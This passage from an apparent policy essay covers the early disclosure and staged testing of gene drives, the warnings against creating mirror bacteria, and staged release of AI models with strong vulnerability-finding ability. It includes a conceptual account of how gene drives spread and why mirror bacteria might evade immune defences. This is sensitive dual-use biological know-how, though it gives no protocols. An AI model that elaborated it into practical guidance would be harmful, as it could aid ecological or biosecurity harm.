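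Still, the design of the first pause helped. Berg and colleagues stopped before anyone had done the most worrying experiments, said what should happen next and named an agency to do it. NIH issued its guidelines less than two years after the letter. Because NIH paid for much of the research, it could enforce the guidelines without waiting for Congress, and it kept a standing committee to revise them. The flu researchers stopped after doing their experiments, and no comparable committee took responsibility for the problem. Officials wrote a new policy after each scandal or change of political mood, and most did not last long enough for anyone to learn much from them.

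Luck also played a large part. If the mouse experiments had shown that recombinant bacteria could easily spread cancer viruses, NIH would have had to tighten its rules just as an industry was forming around the technique, and the Asilomar agreement might have collapsed. The institution that came out of the first pause has mostly had the easier job of relaxing its rules. NIH's 2026 draft would give local biosafety committees some of the harder work by requiring their institutions to report every incident in a high-containment laboratory to NIH, including possible exposures to natural pathogens.

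## Gene drives, published before they were built and tested by stages

NIH wrote its rules for recombinant DNA to keep engineered organisms inside the laboratory, but scientists who work on gene drives eventually want to release them into the wild. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that almost all of a carrier's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so a small release can change a whole wild population. The main hope is to use one against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures in UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* (2026). The biologists who proposed the modern version described it publicly before anyone had built one, so gene drives are an unusually good test of early disclosure.

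### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass one on at random. If an altered gene makes up 1% of the copies in a population and has no effect on survival, it stays at about 1%. If it harms its carriers, natural selection gradually removes it. Releasing a few modified insects therefore usually has little lasting effect.

In *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (2014), Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues explained how the gene-editing enzyme Cas9 could get around this. Cas9 cuts DNA wherever the sequence matches a short guide molecule. To make a drive, a biologist inserts the genes for Cas9 and its guide into a chromosome at the place the guide matches. When an animal inherits the drive from one parent and a normal chromosome from the other, Cas9 cuts the normal one. The cell repairs the break using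 the other chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across. If this happens in the cells that produce sperm or eggs, nearly all the animal's offspring inherit the drive, and the copying repeats in each of them.

Suppose released animals make up 1% of a population, and each carrier of the altered gene has 10% fewer offspring. The table shows the gene's share of all copies in the population, assuming random mating and perfect copying.

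| Generation | Without a drive | With a drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.81% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.66% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.54% | 30% |
| 8 | 0.44% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.35% | 99% |

While the drive is rare, almost every carrier mates with a non-carrier and passes the drive to all of their offspring, instead of the half that would inherit an ordinary gene. The drive's share therefore grows each generation by a factor of about 2 × (1 − s), where s is the fraction by which the drive reduces its carriers' number of offspring. In this example the factor is 1.8. A drive can spread from a small release even if it reduces its carriers' number of offspring by nearly half.

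A gene drive can spread a trait that destroys a population. Austin Burt of Imperial College London, who proposed drives based on DNA-cutting enzymes in 2003, suggested using them to disrupt a gene that animals need for fertility. Carriers with one working copy would breed almost normally, but the population would crash once most animals had none. Another design makes nearly all offspring male.

Real drives perform less well than the one in the table. A cell sometimes repairs the cut without copying the drive, and may leave a changed sequence that no longer matches the guide. Esvelt and colleagues proposed cutting several nearby sites at once to make such resistance less likely. Drives work only in species that reproduce sexually, and they spread faster in species that breed quickly. A drive might take a year or less to spread through some insects, but centuries in a long-lived species.

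Mosquitoes cross national borders, and Esvelt and colleagues considered it nearly certain that gene drives would too. A government that approved a release could in effect be deciding for its neighbours.

### Publishing before building

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist then at Harvard, and his colleagues published their proposal on 17 July 2014. The same day, Esvelt and nine other scientists, including the political scientist Kenneth Oye, called in the journal *Science* for public discussion and closer scrutiny by regulators, as MIT Technology Review's *Protect Society from Our Inventions, Say Genome-Editing Scientists* reported. Nobody had yet published an engineered drive that could spread through a wild population.

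They had little reason to think that silence would prevent a gene drive from being built. Burt's design was already public, and a growing number of laboratories had enough experience with Cas9 to try building it. The hope of stopping malaria made an attempt almost inevitable. *Harnessing gene drive* (2017) later warned more starkly that small groups of scientists might now be able to alter entire wild populations on their own.

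Publishing early would also give other people time to prepare. Oye argued that scientists needed time to evaluate the risks and develop safeguards, that legislators needed time to work out the rules, and that the public deserved an informed debate. Existing rules suited gene drives badly. American regulators treated altered DNA in an animal as a veterinary medicine, so a developer had to prove it safe for the animal even if the drive was meant to wipe out that species. Security rules relied on lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a gene drive is neither. The Cartagena Protocol, the main international agreement on modified organisms, covered their movement across borders but set no standard for assessing a drive's effects, and the United States had not ratified it.

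The proposal included possible safeguards. A "reversal" drive could spread through an altered population and overwrite the first change, and an "immunising" drive could alter the target sequence beforehand so that an unwanted drive could not cut it. The ten scientists wanted developers to build and test both alongside any drive that might spread in the wild. They admitted that restoring a DNA sequence would not necessarily restore the ecosystem.

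The main objection to early disclosure, as with software flaws, is that it also helps attackers, but this danger is fairly limited for gene drives. A saboteur trying to damage a crop quickly would have to release many organisms, and seed companies that test for foreign DNA would probably notice. Farmers who save their own seed would be more exposed, but a drive needs generations to spread, which leaves time to find it and respond. These limits don't apply to a pandemic virus, which can cross the world in weeks, and Esvelt has since argued against publishing research that identifies viruses capable of causing pandemics.

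Disclosure did not let the authors decide who would build the first drive. In early 2015 Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, biologists in San Diego, reported one in fruit flies. If the flies had escaped, they might have spread the genetic change to wild flies. The two groups then worked with others on a common set of precautions. According to the Wyss Institute's *Safeguarding gene drives*, 26 scientists took part, with Esvelt among the leaders.

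In *Safeguarding gene drive experiments in the laboratory*, Akbari, Bellen and colleagues (2015) disagreed about which precautions were necessary but unanimously recommended combining several strict kinds of confinement where possible, because any single one could fail. Besides using locked rooms and sealed containers, a laboratory can work where escaped insects would find no mates. It can also put Cas9 and its guide RNA on separate chromosomes, so that the complete drive does not copy itself, or target the drive at an artificial sequence absent from wild insects.

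The agreement was voluntary, and nobody was responsible for checking that every laboratory followed it. But researchers reached it about a year after the first proposal, when very few laboratories had built a gene drive. That timing is the best evidence that publishing early helped.

### From cages to open release

The WHO and the US National Academies both recommended testing in stages. The WHO issued its framework for genetically modified mosquitoes in 2014 and updated it in 2021. In *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), the National Academies found too little evidence to support releasing a gene drive, but favoured continued laboratory research and highly controlled field trials.

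Developers begin in the laboratory, where they must show that the drive behaves as designed over many generations and does not, for instance, make mosquitoes better at carrying disease. Next they run a confined field trial, in large outdoor cages or at an isolated site, to show that the drive still works in natural conditions and that the confinement holds. Then they make open releases, starting small. These must first change the mosquito population as intended and eventually reduce the number of people who fall ill. Monitoring for resistance and ecological damage continues once wider use begins.

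In 2018 a group at Imperial College London reported a gene drive that eliminated caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 11 generations. News Ghana's *Inside the science* describes how Target Malaria, an international research consortium, moves from small cages to larger indoor spaces that imitate natural conditions. Its researchers compare the insects' lifespan, biting and resistance to insecticide with those of wild mosquitoes, and use mathematical models to predict how a drive would spread.

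The difficulty comes at the first open release. Unlike a small release of ordinary modified insects, a small release of a self-sustaining drive may not stay small. The ten scientists of 2014 sensibly advised against holding first tests where the target species lives, but tests held elsewhere reveal little about the wild population. An isolated island is a compromise, provided no mosquitoes are carried off it. Eventually someone has to release the drive into a population connected to others, and that decision carries much of the risk that the earlier steps were supposed to reduce.

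### Drives that run out

*Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) proposes a technical way around this problem, a drive that loses its power to spread. The drive's parts form a chain. In a chain of three, part C makes part B copy itself, and B makes part A copy itself. A carries the trait the designers want to spread.

Nothing makes C copy itself, so only half of a carrier's offspring inherit it. If a carrier and its descendants keep mating with wild animals, the chance that a descendant has C is one in two after one generation, one in four after two, and about one in a thousand after ten. Natural selection also removes C if it harms its carriers. As C disappears, B stops spreading, and then A does too. A larger release or a longer chain spreads the trait further.

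A drive of this kind makes staged diffusion possible again, because people can try it in one area first. It also lets a community decide mostly for itself. But it requires larger and probably repeated releases, which would be a serious drawback across the vast range of Africa's malaria mosquitoes. A self-sustaining drive is attractive there because it could reach villages that health services do not.

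### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria began in 2012, led by Imperial College London and funded mainly by the Gates Foundation and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Its partner in Burkina Faso was the Institute of Health Sciences Research (IRSS, its French initials). The country had an estimated 8.1 million malaria cases and more than 16,000 deaths in 2023, according to a Target Malaria press release (2025).

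The consortium planned to release mosquitoes with two simpler modifications before trying one with a gene drive. It would first release sterile males, whose modification would disappear when they died. It would then release fertile males that had mostly sons. Male mosquitoes do not bite, and without a drive this "male bias" gene should gradually die out.

Before each release, Target Malaria asked the village for a collective agreement. A doctor running a drug trial can ask each patient for consent and leave out those who refuse, but a mosquito released in one yard may fly into the next. If every resident had to consent, one person could block the release for everyone else. A collective agreement avoids this but leaves other questions, such as who speaks for the village and how far from the release site people need to be asked. The consortium employed ethnologists and public engagement specialists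 to help with these questions.

Before the first release, Moloo (2018) objected that the agreement of a handful of residents was not enough for a technology with potentially far-reaching effects. She wanted a clear threshold for informed consent because the project would set a precedent for others. Her objection is much stronger for a gene drive than for sterile males, but it was reasonable to raise it then because agreeing to the first step also helps the project reach the last.

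Target Malaria released the sterile males in 2019, the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa. Researchers marked the insects, recaptured some, and reported in 2022 that the modified males survived less well and did not travel as far as unmodified ones. The staged approach worked as intended, because the researchers learned about this weakness from insects that could not reproduce.

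The second release came six years later. Burkina Faso's biosafety agency authorised it on 11 July 2025, and the environmental agency gave a favourable opinion four days later. A health research ethics committee also approved it. Target Malaria says the communities at its field sites had agreed. On 11 August its researchers released about 16,000 male-bias mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan.

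A week later, police raided the IRSS. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, cites the minutes of a meeting between the scientists and the science minister, according to which officers sealed the laboratories as crime scenes and searched everyone for mosquitoes in their pockets. The government ended the project on 22 August. The scientists killed the mosquitoes they still had, and an official team sprayed the village with insecticide.

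The government's reasons are not entirely clear. Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, reported that the ministry's announcement gave none. UA.News later listed biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty as reasons. The biosafety agency that authorised the release works under the same ministry that stopped it six weeks later.

A Burkinabe coalition that monitors biotechnology had campaigned against the project. Its spokesman, Ali Tapsoba, told APA News that gene drives were controversial and unpredictable, and that safer alternatives existed (*Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*, 2025). The coalition warned that a drive could wipe out a species and that its effects might be irreversible. It also objected to the use of mosquito eggs from London and Italy. Pulselive Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project* reports that critics spoke of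 "scientific neo-colonialism".

Target Malaria replied that it had obeyed Burkina Faso's laws since 2012 and had all the required permits, and that the released insects contained no gene drive. It said it respected the decision and wanted to keep talking to the country.

False rumours also circulated that the project was spreading disease or sterilising people. Kupferschmidt quotes Mark Duerksen, an analyst at a centre funded by the US Department of Defense, who sees a wider pattern of disinformation in the region, often linked to Russian networks. Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in a 2022 coup, had already revoked the licences of many foreign organisations. Disinformation and nationalism probably made the project easier to stop, but they do not show that the coalition's objections were wrong. Esvelt and colleagues had themselves warned in 2014 that some designs could cause extinctions.

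### The moratorium votes

Campaigners were meanwhile seeking an international moratorium on releasing gene-drive organisms, and they proposed one at the 2018 conference of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty on protecting nature. The planned release in Burkina Faso had prompted the proposal, although its sterile males contained no drive. More than a hundred scientists signed a letter opposing the moratorium. Governments rejected the proposal and agreed instead to proceed cautiously and assess each case. They also said that developers should seek or obtain the consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities "where appropriate", which left national governments considerable discretion.

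The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, had been more willing to support a halt. Its resolutions influence conservation policy but do not bind governments. In 2004 it called for a moratorium on further releases of all genetically modified organisms. GMWatch's *The full spec on World Conservation Union's call for a GM moratorium* (2004) gives the vote as 84 to 48 among state members and 219 to 22 among non-governmental ones.

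The IUCN was more divided by its October 2025 congress in Abu Dhabi. Members first adopted a policy on synthetic biology, which includes gene drives. *Innovation wins*, by the biotechnology group Revive & Restore, puts the vote at 88% in favour. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2025) welcomed the policy but said it was not a blanket endorsement.

The next day they voted on Motion 133, which would have asked members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms that could reproduce in nature until a later congress decided otherwise. The draft in IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) allowed contained research but was broad enough to cover fertile male-bias mosquitoes as well as gene drives.

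Supporters of the moratorium argued that releases would be irreversible and could spread across borders. In *Support for motion 133* (2025), an ethics group in the IUCN French Committee also appealed to the union's founding values and its responsibility to future generations. Grist reported that Indigenous-led groups were among those lobbying for the moratorium. Minderoo, an Australian member, tried to block the motion on procedural grounds, arguing that it contradicted what governments had agreed in 2018.

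Members approved five amendments and then rejected the amended motion. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025) calls the defeat narrow, and GMWatch (2025), which supported the moratorium, says it failed by a single vote. The vote was too close to count as a settled judgment in favour of releases.

The argument continued under the biodiversity treaty in 2026. Synthetic biology drew intense debate at a meeting of the treaty's scientific advisers in Nairobi that summer, according to Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026). Developing countries worried that they would bear the risks while richer countries kept the patents and profits. The full conference in Yerevan in October adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*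 mentions no moratorium among the results.

### Consent, delay and veto

By November 2026, more than twelve years after Esvelt and colleagues published their proposal, nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. Early disclosure does not fully explain this, because the drives also took years to develop. But the delay gave researchers time to agree on laboratory precautions and design drives that stop spreading on their own, and gave opponents time to organise.

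In Burkina Faso, Target Malaria did most of what supporters of early engagement recommend. It arrived years before it had a gene drive to release, worked through a national institute, and obtained consent from the villages at its field sites. The government later changed its position and stopped the project anyway. Unlike the Cambridge review board, the villagers did not advise the authority that could stop the work, and the ministry could end the project regardless of their views.

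It is hard to say who spoke for the people affected. The villagers could speak for themselves about a release of male mosquitoes that carried no drive. The national government had legal authority, but it had come to power through a coup. The coalition raised serious concerns, but nobody had elected it. People who will catch malaria in the next decade have the most to gain from a drive that works, and no organisation represented them in the decision. Many of them could die because of a long delay, but nobody can say how many, because no field trial has shown that a drive reduces malaria.

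The case also exposes a weakness in staged testing, which relies on people judging each step by its own risks. Opponents in Burkina Faso were mainly worried about where the steps were leading, so a modest release attracted much of the opposition that an actual gene drive would have faced. This may make the next step harder. Mark Benedict, a mosquito geneticist formerly of Target Malaria, told Kupferschmidt that finding sites for field tests had become much more difficult. Nakkazi (2025), in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research*, reported that the decision had also disrupted plans in Uganda.

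Ugandan researchers are still studying male-bias mosquitoes indoors, and Target Malaria hopes to field-test a gene drive in an African country by 2030. About 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra in May 2026 to discuss how to regulate such projects. Ifedayo Adetifa, the former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants each country to assess the evidence itself, own its data and make the final decision, according to UA.News. He also asks who would be liable for damage and whether anyone could stop a release.

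National control would suit a drive that dies out near where people release it. For a self-sustaining drive, governments would first have to agree on how to decide together. If every country in the mosquito's range had a veto, one refusal could keep the drive from all the others, but without vetoes the drive would eventually reach countries that had refused it.

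## Mirror life, a warning years before the capability

Esvelt and colleagues published their gene drive proposal less than a year before another laboratory reported a working drive. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria much further ahead, when they thought nobody could make them for at least a decade. Several of the scientists had previously hoped to make one, but the group recommended that nobody do so unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

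### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Chemists call this property chirality, and Louis Pasteur discovered it in the 1840s. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. For example, DNA contains right-handed sugars, and proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids.

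Handedness matters because molecules in the body work by fitting together, and a mirror-image molecule often fits no better than a left hand in a right glove. People can taste left-handed glucose but get no energy from it. According to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article from the National University of Singapore, this sugar was once patented as a calorie-free sweetener but cost too much to produce.

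The poor fit also makes mirror molecules useful in medicine. Enzymes break them down slowly and they provoke little immune response, so a drug made from them can last longer in the body. Etelcalcetide, which doctors give to dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce, so a laboratory spill would not spread.

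A mirror bacterium would be a whole cell made of reversed molecules, and it could multiply. Viruses and predatory microbes kill huge numbers of bacteria in nature, and immune systems fight the ones that infect plants and animals. All of these rely heavily on recognising the shapes of molecules, so they might work poorly against a mirror bacterium. Most antibiotics are also chiral, so they would probably have little effect. Chemists could make mirror versions, but antibiotics work much less well when the patient's immune system is not also fighting the infection.

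A mirror bacterium could use fewer of the nutrients around it, which would be a clear disadvantage. But it would not necessarily starve, because some nutrients have no handedness. James Smith, one of the 38 scientists, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that growing would be enough for a mirror bacterium to cause harm.

In the worst case the scientists described, mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The scientists could not rule this out, though they did not claim it was likely. In their technical report, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, they saw "little realistic prospect" that releasing mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria would prevent large and irreversible harm.

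### The scientists who changed their minds

In 2018 the National Science Foundation, an American government funder, held a workshop to find new goals for synthetic biology, and one of the ideas was a mirror cell. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute later recalled that none of the 80 or 90 specialists in the room thought it was a bad idea. By his account, reported in DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the workshop led to funding for several groups to begin the work. Glass and Kate Adamala, another synthetic biologist, were among those who started.

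The experts at the workshop missed the danger because it fell outside their field. Synthetic biologists knew how a mirror cell might be built, but predicting what it would do outside the laboratory required knowledge of immune systems and ecology. The group behind the 2024 warning included immunologists, ecologists and plant pathologists as well as synthetic biologists. Several people had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal, but the group's joint analysis persuaded them that nobody should create such organisms.

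Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues published the warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They worked in nine countries, according to a press release from JCVI, Glass's institute. The group included two Nobel laureates and Craig Venter, who had led the private effort to sequence the human genome.

Two coauthors later wrote in Think Global Health that scientists could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. DeMarco cites an estimated cost of about $500 million, and Smith gives a range of $500 million to $1 billion. A small terrorist group could not afford such a project, but many governments and some very rich individuals could.

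"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" described few benefits that could offset the risks. Mirror bacteria might help manufacture mirror molecules for drugs, but chemists can make those in other ways. The paper therefore recommended that scientists not do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. It encouraged research on the danger itself, such as studies of how the immune system responds to mirror molecules.

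In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research who seldom call for a ban, and they would reconsider this one if compelling evidence showed the risk to be acceptable. That evidence will be hard to get, because the only conclusive test would require making a mirror bacterium. After the Berg letter, by contrast, biologists could test the feared bacteria in mice. Experiments with mirror molecules could weaken the case for a ban by showing that immune systems recognise them better than expected, but they could not show how a living cell would behave in soil or the sea. The ban may therefore be permanent in practice, even though it is meant to be conditional.

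### From the warning to a funding ban

Some of the authors helped plan meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore in 2025 to examine their findings. Others took part in a panel at that year's American Society for Microbiology conference. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) comments on a separate workshop on biosafety and biosecurity.

In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief, *Mirror Life*. The board considers the risks from mirror molecules low and those from self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". It wants a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone can make a mirror organism. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Straits Times.

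The United States was the first government known to have put the warning into a funding rule. A footnote in its July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research includes the "creation of mirror organisms" in the work that federal money may not fund. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must also report each year on any dangerous research funded by others. This could give the government early notice of a privately funded project at a university, though not at a company that takes no federal money. The policy does not restrict most purely computational work, so a researcher may usually design a dangerous organism on a computer but may not use federal money to build it.

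No binding international ban on creating mirror life existed in the autumn of 2026. Scientists and policymakers met in Singapore on 28 and 29 September to develop recommendations. In July, the research organisation RAND had proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news.

The Economist also called for much stricter rules on mirror-life research in an article that Interia republished in Polish as *Trwają prace nad "życiem lustrzanym"*. It argued that every country capable of this research should agree not to fund it and should ban both private and public work. Suppliers would have to report suspicious orders for reversed molecules, and AI companies would have to stop their public models from helping with mirror biochemistry. The Economist doubted that a voluntary agreement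 like the one at Asilomar would be enough, because biotechnology is now far larger, more profitable and more international, and China has become a major participant.

### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in this debate accepts mirror drugs, and few people defend building a mirror bacterium. The dispute is about the research in between. Scientists have already made enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material, and methods for making large mirror proteins are improving. These advances could lead to better drugs, but they could also provide some of the parts of a mirror cell.

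What scientists learn about assembling a cell from ordinary molecules may also one day help someone assemble one from mirror molecules. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that they had assembled a synthetic cell with normal handedness, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, though The Straits Times does not count it as alive. Banning all research that could contribute to a mirror cell would stop much of synthetic biology, but banning only the final step would leave very little time to catch someone who was about to take it.

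The Straits Times suggests increasing scrutiny gradually. Work on useful molecules would continue freely, and oversight would tighten when a project began combining abilities that together brought a replicating mirror cell closer. This seems better than a single cutoff because the danger comes mostly from the combination. But someone has to notice the combination, which is difficult if the parts come from different laboratories in different countries.

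The American policy shows how hard it is to write this into a rule. The independent board reviews only research with the potential to produce a banned outcome, meaning experts see more than a trivial chance of it. No experiment in 2026 was likely to produce a mirror bacterium, so most of the earlier research probably falls outside the rule. As the science advances, the same kind of experiment could come under review without a change to the policy. The weakness is that officials judge one project at a time. Ten projects might each have a negligible chance of producing a mirror organism but together solve most of the remaining problems.

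The policy also leaves the first judgment to the scientist who wants to do the experiment. Reviewers at the scientist's institution and then the independent board can correct it, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists say their work raises no concern. Only specialists can make many of these judgments, but the 2018 workshop is a good reason to include people from other fields. A global forum like the one the UN's advisers want could bring both groups together, though it would need a way to make its red lines binding.

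### Is the warning exaggerated or premature?

Some scientists doubt that the danger is close enough to justify a campaign. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image biological systems, told Chemistry World that he supported a cautious approach but did not think anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future (*Pause work on 'mirror life', recommends panel of international experts*). The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that some researchers thought it unwise to call for moratoriums before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or documented a threat from it.

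Others question the biology. British scientific advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells, kz24.news reports. That difficulty would matter most for microbes that must attach to or enter cells. Smith's point about growth partly answers this, because bacteria multiplying in the blood or tissues can do serious harm without entering any cells. But nobody knows whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food there to multiply quickly. Michael Kay, another of the 38 authors, conceded in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

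The case for restraint does not require a precise estimate of the risk. If chemists can provide most of the benefits of a mirror bacterium in other ways, even a small chance of an irreversible disaster is a good reason not to build it. The argument is much weaker for the earlier research, where a ban could deprive patients of new medicines. Critics who think the danger is remote therefore have a better case against broad restrictions on mirror chemistry than against a ban on the organism itself.

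A public warning might also give someone the idea of building a mirror bacterium. Nobody has a working method for making one, unlike the bird flu researchers, who had finished their experiments and could describe methods that worked. The cost and difficulty put the project out of reach of most people who might want to misuse it. But a long technical report on feasibility can draw attention to the remaining obstacles, and the UN's advisers expect further progress to make the work cheaper and open it to more people.

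Keeping quiet would also have been risky, because well-meaning scientists were already working towards mirror cells with public money and had no reason to stop as long as they thought the idea harmless. Private warnings to laboratories and funders would not have reached researchers who joined the field later. Publishing the warning was probably the right choice, although the case for publishing technical details will weaken as the capability gets closer.

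### What a ten-year lead makes possible

If the estimate was right, the earliest date for a mirror bacterium is around the end of 2034, about eight years after the latest American policy. That adaptation buffer is far longer than the buffer for most of the AI capabilities Toner discusses. Toner wants people to use the time to build defences, but nobody has a convincing way to defend whole ecosystems against mirror bacteria. Better detection and mirror antibiotics might protect some people but would not protect wild plants and animals. The time is therefore most useful for preventing anyone from creating mirror bacteria.

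Mirror bacteria are easier to prevent now than they will be later. No company sells a product that depends on them and few careers depend on making them, so funders could refuse to support the work without closing an industry. Governments also have less reason to compete than they did over the atomic bomb, because a mirror bacterium could infect the people of the country that released it as easily as its enemies.

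Eight years is plenty of time for funders to change their rules, but a treaty could easily take longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 24 years after the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The estimate could also be wrong. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that an AI model more capable than any today could considerably shorten the time needed. The American policy requires a review at least every four years, which allows for two reviews before the end of 2034. A sudden advance between them could leave the rules out of date.

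### Whether existing bodies cover mirror life

The Biological Weapons Convention would apply to a mirror bacterium that a government developed as a weapon. But it allows peaceful research, so a scientist who made one out of curiosity would probably not violate it, however dangerous the result. The Convention also has no inspectors to check what governments are doing. In September 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) was holding discussions on how scientific advice and practical tools could strengthen it (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*). In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argued that new measures should cover the full range of biological threats, including those that AI makes possible. Neither a broader Convention nor better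 advice would be enough to stop a peaceful project that member states had not agreed to ban.

Laboratory safety rules cover peaceful research, but usually allow dangerous work in a sufficiently secure building. According to the 2024 paper, containment could reduce the risk from mirror bacteria, but human error or evolution might still defeat it. A small leak that might be tolerable with an ordinary pathogen could be disastrous if mirror bacteria spread without natural enemies.

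Many existing rules also depend on recognising a known organism or genetic sequence. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that synthetic cells expose the limits of this approach, because they range from chemical assemblies that cannot reproduce to cells with their own genomes. She favours judging them by their properties, intended use and place of use. A rule based on properties could cover any mirror organism that can reproduce, including one on no list of pathogens. To close the gap, every country able to do the work would have to apply that rule to private as well as public laboratories.

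## AI models that find software flaws, and who gets them first

Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, so scientists and funders can still agree not to try, but a company that has already trained a dangerous AI model has to decide who may use it. OpenAI faced a mild version of this decision in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent English. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam, so at first it released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It released the 355 million and 774 million parameter versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

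OpenAI spent the nine months watching for misuse and working with outside researchers, and published the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Readers found GPT-2's text credible, extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and detection software recognised its output about 95% of the time. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is only weak evidence that the staged release prevented harm, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, and because two graduate students at Brown University had published their own full-size version in August. OpenAI kept the approach anyway. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, to customers it had approved, and later adopted gradual deployment as a general policy.

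In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model because the model could find and exploit flaws in software that much of the world relies on.

### How software flaws become public

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break into a program, steal data from it or stop it working. The developer can usually write a repair, called a patch, and send it to users. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the developer does not yet know about, so no patch exists.

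Many people who look for vulnerabilities work outside the company that makes the software. They report what they find, often through a "bug bounty" programme that pays for each valid report. As Mosk (2026) explains in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, they commonly give the company a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a patch before they publish the details. The deadline pressures the company to act, and withholding the details until then keeps the flaw from attackers. A published vulnerability normally receives a number in an international list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so everyone can refer to the same flaw.

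This custom works best if nobody else is likely to find the flaw during the 90 days. Better search tools make it more likely that someone will, and word of a flaw can also leak. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that word of two serious flaws in the widely used programming languages PHP and Java got out before the planned date that autumn, and developers had to rush out the fixes.

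Publishing a flaw is also dangerous, because attackers read the notices too and many users are slow to update. AI is shortening the time those users have to update before an attack. Google's security researchers found at least one operation in which an AI system turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

### Project Glasswing

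Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model's ability to find software vulnerabilities came from improvements in reasoning about code and in working without supervision, not from training specifically for that task. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

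Outside tests supported the claim that this was a large advance. The British AI Security Institute found that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. The model also completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show how the model would do against an alert security team.

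Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because attackers could use the same skills, and it did not yet have safeguards that would reliably block dangerous requests. It also expected similar abilities to spread soon. Through Project Glasswing, it tried to use the adaptation buffer by giving defenders the model while attackers had nothing as good.

The twelve launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. They could use the model to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic gave the same access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure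 open-source software.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. By then, the first partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the best defensive tools.

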